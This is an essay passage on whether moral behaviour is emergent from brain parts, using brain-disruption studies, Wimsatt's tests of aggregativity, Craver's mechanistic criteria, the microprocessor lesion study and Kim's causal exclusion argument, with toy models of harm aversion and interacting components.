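Milgram's experiments, and Darley and Batson's, produced differences in behaviour as large as those in many brain experiments. Being in a hurry cut the share of seminarians who helped by 53 percentage points, while disrupting the right DLPFC raised the share of very unfair offers that people accepted by about 35 points. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but behaviour can clearly change a great deal without a change in brain tissue.

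It also does not show which part of the person, if any, has changed. The harm-aversion model makes this precise. As in the earlier example, someone offers a participant money if a stranger receives five more shocks, and the participant accepts if the value of accepting, *V*, is above zero.

| What changed | κ | Money offered | Shocks the person notices | *V* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 10 | 5 | −0.5 | Refuse |
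| Harm aversion fell | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | +2.5 | Accept |
| The offer doubled | 0.7 | 20 | 5 | +2.5 | Accept |
| The person overlooked the shocks | 0.7 | 10 | 0 | +3.0 | Accept |

The stranger receives the same five shocks in each of the last three rows, but only one of the three people giving them cares less about hurting others. The person in the third row resembles someone under stronger temptation, and the person in the fourth resembles a seminarian too hurried to notice the man in the doorway. Hypocrisy that appears after stimulation aimed at the vmPFC could also come from a change in what people value or notice.

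Researchers can distinguish these cases by varying the situation as well as the person. If the offer returns to 10 units, the person in the third row refuses again and the person in the second still accepts. If someone points out the shocks, the person in the fourth row refuses. The same check matters for patients, whose circumstances often change along with their brains. A man who loses his job and his friends after a head injury faces new temptations and frustrations, which may cause some of his bad behaviour. Giving him the same standard choices as a healthy person removes that difference during the test, but not the effects of having lived with it for years.

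## What disruption can prove about emergence

If researchers rule out a change in circumstances and establish that altering part of a person's brain changed how that person treats others, they have shown that the behaviour depends on that part, but not that it is emergent, because a sum also depends on its parts. Taking a brick off a pile makes the pile lighter, for example, but the pile's weight is just the sum of the bricks' weights. To tell an emergent property from a sum, researchers have to look at how the effects of several changes combine.

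### Wimsatt's four tests

The philosopher William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions that a property would meet if the whole were nothing more than the sum of its parts. He counts a property as emergent if it fails any of them.

- Swapping parts: the property stays the same when parts trade places or when equivalent parts replace them.
- Adding or removing parts: the property changes in amount but not in kind.
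- Taking apart and reassembling: the property stays the same however someone divides the whole and puts it back together.
- No interaction: the parts neither boost nor hinder one another's contributions.

The mass of a pile of bricks meets all four conditions. Volume can fail them, since salt water takes up less space than the salt and the water did separately. An electronic oscillator fails them more thoroughly, because a resistor, a capacitor and an inductor oscillate only if wired together in the right way. Engineers can still calculate its frequency from its parts, so a property can be emergent in this sense and still be fully explained. Wimsatt (1997) says in *Aggregativity* that most scientists use the word this way. Bedau's definition is stricter, and he would probably call the oscillator merely resultant, because a short derivation explains it.

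Morality fails the swapping test, at least for judgement. Damage to the vmPFC and damage to the hippocampus can push people's answers to dilemmas in opposite directions, so the two areas are not interchangeable. The maze habit in Lashley's rats came closer to passing, since the rats lost it whichever area of a given size he destroyed. This is a problem for the view that morality is an indivisible whole. If damage anywhere in the cortex impaired morality equally, it would be more like weight than like an oscillator, at least on this test.

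Removing parts has produced mixed results. Lockwood's patients with vmPFC damage earned about a quarter less for a stranger than other people did, which is a change in amount. The accountant EVR reasoned about moral problems as well as ever while his life fell apart, which looks more like a change in kind.

Nobody can take a person apart and reassemble them, but Flack's experiment on macaques is a rough equivalent for a group. When three males were removed, the others lost more grooming partners than the missing males alone would explain, so the network was more than the sum of its members' ties.

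### Concern multiplied by understanding

The interaction test is the most useful one for individual people. As a toy case, suppose that how well someone treats others, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends on how much they care and how well they read other people's intentions:

conduct = concern × reading of intentions

The person in the table starts with a concern of 0.8 and reads intentions perfectly.

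| What changes | Concern | Reading of intentions | Conduct | Conduct if the losses simply added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Concern halves | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reading of intentions halves | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both halve | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each change alone causes a loss of 0.4, but making both leaves 0.2, not the zero you would get by adding the losses. The combined loss is smaller because misreading people matters less in someone who has less concern to act on. A researcher who altered only one component at a time could not tell whether the components multiply or add.

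The toy case also shows why it can be a mistake to ask how much of a person's morality comes from each component. If either concern or the reading of intentions fell to zero, conduct would too, so each component would seem to be responsible for 100% of the behaviour.

However, a product isn't always a sign of emergence. Wimsatt describes an idealised chain of amplifiers, each of which multiplies the signal it receives. The total amplification is a product, but he counts it as passing all four tests because the order and grouping of the amplifiers make no difference and engineers measure loudness in decibels, which add up. We could do the same with the toy case by counting halvings. Halving concern lowers the result by one step, as does halving the reading of intentions, and doing both lowers it by two. Whether the components interact therefore depends on the scale, and nobody knows the right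 scale for moral conduct.

A reversal is better evidence, because no change of scale can remove it as long as better conduct still gets a higher score. For example, if poorer mentalising lowered a caring person's conduct from 0.8 to 0.4 but raised a manipulative person's from 0.1 to 0.2, the effects of mentalising and care could not simply add up on any scale. Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr found that the same stimulation of the right lateral prefrontal cortex raised giving under threat of punishment and lowered it otherwise. This reversal shows that the area does not contribute a fixed amount of generosity, although the interaction is between a brain area and a situation rather than between two components.

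The Canadian therapy programme that Rice and colleagues studied may be another example, since psychopaths reoffended more after treatment and other offenders reoffended less. But they compared existing groups, which may have differed in other ways.

### An experiment on two components at once

To test for interaction in people, researchers would have to alter two components separately and together. They could randomly assign volunteers to four groups, each taking either citalopram or a placebo and then receiving magnetic stimulation of either the right TPJ or a control area. Each volunteer would then choose between more money for themselves and fewer electric shocks for a stranger who had earlier cost them money by accident. Sparing this stranger should depend both on an aversion to harm and on recognising that the stranger meant no harm.

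In Crockett's 2015 experiment, citalopram raised the price people put on shocking a stranger from 44p to 73p. Suppose that stimulating the TPJ lowers the price on placebo by a quarter, from 44p to 33p. People who receive both treatments should then ask for 62p (73 − 11) if the effects add up, or about 55p (three-quarters of 73) if they multiply. The researchers would also need to check that the drug did not affect mentalising and that the stimulation did not affect harm aversion, as Sternberg's definition of separate processes requires.

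The experiment would need roughly 1,700 people, about 430 in each of four groups, to reliably detect an interaction as large as Yuan's average effect for excitatory stimulation. Detecting a difference of that size between two groups takes only about 215 people in each. The interaction requires larger groups because its estimate combines the random error of all four.

Mild treatments make the problem worse. If both components in the toy case fell by 10% instead of 50%, conduct would fall to 0.648, while adding the separate losses predicts 0.64. The difference is only 0.008, compared with 0.2 when both components halve. The gentle, temporary changes that are ethical to make in volunteers are therefore the least likely to reveal how the components combine.

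### Is the altered part a component?

Damage can also change conduct by harming something that isn't part of the mechanism for moral behaviour. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a criterion for identifying the working parts of a mechanism. Researchers should be able to change the whole by changing the part, and vice versa.

Blood flow shows why both directions matter. When people perform a mental task, more blood flows to the brain areas they are using, so changing the whole changes the blood flow. But Craver points out that preventing the increase would not stop people from performing the task, so the increase isn't one of the working parts. The TPJ seems to meet both requirements, because its activity rises when people judge others' actions and disrupting it changes their judgements.

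In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter object that nobody can meet the second requirement. To show that A affects B, a researcher has to change A in a way that can affect B only through A. But a whole cannot change unless some of its parts do, so anything that changes the whole also changes a part directly.

Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches it. The leaves fold because potassium flows out of certain cells, the pressure in those cells drops, and the tissue collapses. The release of potassium is part of the folding, not a later effect of it. Likewise, when someone is asked to judge a failed poisoning, the change in their TPJ is part of the change in their moral judgement.

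Taken strictly, Craver's criterion would then imply that no mechanism has parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest that if researchers can never change the whole without also changing its parts, the best explanation is that the parts make up the whole.

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, accept that wholes and parts do not cause changes in each other, and they replace the mutual manipulability criterion with a set of experiments on a process that has a beginning and an end. In a tiny worm, for example, a tap on the head activates a particular neuron and the worm backs away. Researchers would run three experiments to show that the neuron belongs to the mechanism.

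1. Tap the worm and check that the neuron fires and the worm backs away.
2. Tap the worm while blocking the neuron, and check that the worm's reaction changes.
3. Stimulate the neuron without a tap, and check that the worm backs away.

The artificial activity must also resemble the natural activity. For instance, overstimulating the neuron can kill it, which a tap on the head would not do.

The experiments on mice that tend unconscious companions come closest to meeting this standard, because researchers both inhibited and activated the circuits. The evidence on people is less complete. Stimulating the TPJ would presumably not produce a moral verdict in someone who had not heard a story to judge, and magnetic pulses probably make neurons fire in unnatural patterns. This doesn't count against the TPJ's role in moral judgement, because Craver and colleagues offer the experiments as sufficient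 evidence, not as a requirement.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that the new criterion can't rule anything out, and that a part can pass every test without linking the start of the process to its end. Suppose that the sight of a victim activates some brain area only in people who are rested, while the area affects helping only in people who are tired. Scans of rested people would show the area becoming active as they help, and blocking or stimulating it in tired people would change how much they help. Yet in neither group would the sight of the victim affect helping through this area.

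This is a practical problem for research on morality, since different teams usually scan, stimulate and examine different people with different tasks. Testing the same people under the same conditions would avoid it. The dispute affects the claim that a part is a component of moral behaviour and not just one of its causes, but Baumgartner and Gebharter agree on the simpler finding that researchers can change a part and watch the whole change.

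### Three ways that damage can mislead

A damaged part may only have kept the system running, like a power supply. Craver and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals. The bicycle won't move without it, but pedalling doesn't change it, and stimulating it can't make the bicycle move. They still count it as a component. Baumgartner and Casini object that gravity and the friction of the road would then count as components too.

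Brain damage poses a similar problem, because it can stop moral behaviour by stopping behaviour in general. People in a coma neither help nor cheat, but this doesn't show that the brainstem, which keeps people awake, is specialised for morality. Researchers can check for this problem by testing whether the damage impairs other abilities to the same extent. Lockwood's patients pass this check because they worked almost as hard as healthy people to earn money for themselves.

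Damage can also affect parts that it does not touch, as the overactive vmPFC in people without a working basolateral amygdala suggests.

The results can mislead even when the effects of a disruption don't spread and researchers know exactly how the system works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on a simulation of the chip that ran early Atari video games. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. For 1,565 transistors, this made no difference. For 1,560, it stopped all three games, and for about 385, it stopped only one or two.

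Some transistors were essential to just one game, such as Donkey Kong. They carry out simple operations, such as helping to add numbers, that happen to matter more in one game than in another. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, that is a double dissociation, even though the chip has no separate module for either game. Similarly, one patient might be unable to judge accidents and another unable to refuse to hurt a stranger for money, without either having lost a module for that ability.

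The comparison between the chip and the brain is limited because the brain has far more parts and can often compensate for the loss of one. Patients lose whole regions rather than single neurons, and Jonas and Kording accept that removing larger pieces of a chip might roughly separate its functions. They also think their experiment would have been more informative if the chip had performed one simple operation instead of a whole game. By that reasoning, tasks such as trading money for shocks are more informative than records of criminal convictions, which depend on many abilities at once.

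*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a related point with a parable. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, and finds that those with faulty displays all have damaged video cards. She has correctly identified a part the display needs, but she still does not know how the computer works.

### Different arrangements, same conduct

Removing a part can fail to reveal its contribution if another part compensates, as one kidney does when the other is lost. This may also be why prairie voles without an oxytocin receptor still bonded.

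Altering two parts at once can reveal that one backs up the other. Suppose that conduct is at 0.8 and that either sympathy or a sense of duty can keep it there alone. Removing either one causes no loss, so adding the separate losses predicts that removing both would cause none. Instead, conduct falls to zero. The combined loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses, whereas in the earlier toy case it was smaller.

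Philosophers disagree about what follows when several arrangements can produce the same property. Wilson (2024) notes in *Replies* that discussions of emergence often treat this as a reason to think the property is not reducible to its parts. Wimsatt disagrees, arguing that we should expect this wherever larger things consist of smaller ones. Many arrangements of cars produce a traffic jam, but each jam still has a complete explanation in terms of its own cars. Wimsatt's argument is persuasive about explaining individual cases, but it leaves open whether a description of one person's neurons would tell us much about other people, whose brains might produce the same moral concern differently.

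### Does any of this bear on strong emergence?

Evidence that brain damage changes moral behaviour does little to show whether that behaviour is strongly emergent, because defenders of strong emergence also expect such changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. D. Broad held in the 1920s that emergent features vary with the lower-level conditions that give rise to them.

The best-known argument against strong emergence comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Applied to someone who returns a lost wallet, it runs as follows.

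1. The person's concern for the owner causes them to return the wallet.
2. This concern depends on the state of their brain and could not be different unless that state were different.
3. The brain state is enough to cause the movements that return the wallet.
4. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in rare coincidences, as when two bullets hit someone at once.

So the concern either is the brain state or has no effects. The fourth step is the exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes the resulting problem as the leading objection to the view that mental causes are distinct from physical ones.

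Believers in strong emergence can reject the third step, but they would then have to hold that physical causes do not fully determine how some neurons behave. To find evidence of this, researchers would have to account for every physical influence on those neurons and still find behaviour left unexplained. Disruption experiments do not attempt this. The choices that Crockett's model failed to predict, for example, could easily be due to noise or to influences that the model leaves out.

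People who think that moral behaviour is weakly emergent usually accept the third step, so for them Kim's argument seems to imply that a person's concern never makes a difference to what they do. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect, and that on this definition the exclusion principle is sometimes false.

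Suppose that many slightly different brain states would all amount to concern for the owner. The person would still have returned the wallet in any of these states, but would have kept it if they had not been concerned. The concern therefore made the difference, not the exact brain state. This reply does not require strong emergence, but it will not convince someone who thinks a cause must physically produce its effect.

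Disruption experiments bear on this reply because it depends on whether different brain states can produce the same concern for others. Evidence that people recover this concern by using undamaged brain areas would support the reply. If only one precise brain state could produce the concern, that state would make as much of a difference as the concern does.

### Why the psychological level often matters more

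Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Guy Kahane (2018), in a chapter also called *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, ask how brain research can help us decide whether to trust a moral judgement. They argue that this decision usually depends on the psychological process behind the judgement. If someone condemns a stranger because of the stranger's race, we know that the judgement is unreliable without seeing a brain scan. If two people weigh the same evidence in the same way, differences in how their neurons carry out that process do not matter. A description of neural activity becomes useful once researchers can infer from it which psychological process the activity carries out.

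That is the same reverse inference that makes brain scans hard to interpret. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane add that different people may use different brain areas for the same process. They cite evidence that psychopaths may process emotion in the lateral frontal cortex, while other people usually use other areas. One area may also have different effects. The amygdala may help someone to see abhorrent behaviour as bad, but it may also contribute to hostility towards outsiders.

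Their argument is about judgement, but it applies to conduct too. If a drug made the amygdala less active, one person might become less troubled by cruelty and another might become less hostile to foreigners. Their brain scans could show the same change, so to know whose behaviour had become worse, researchers would have to find out what each person had stopped feeling, and towards whom.
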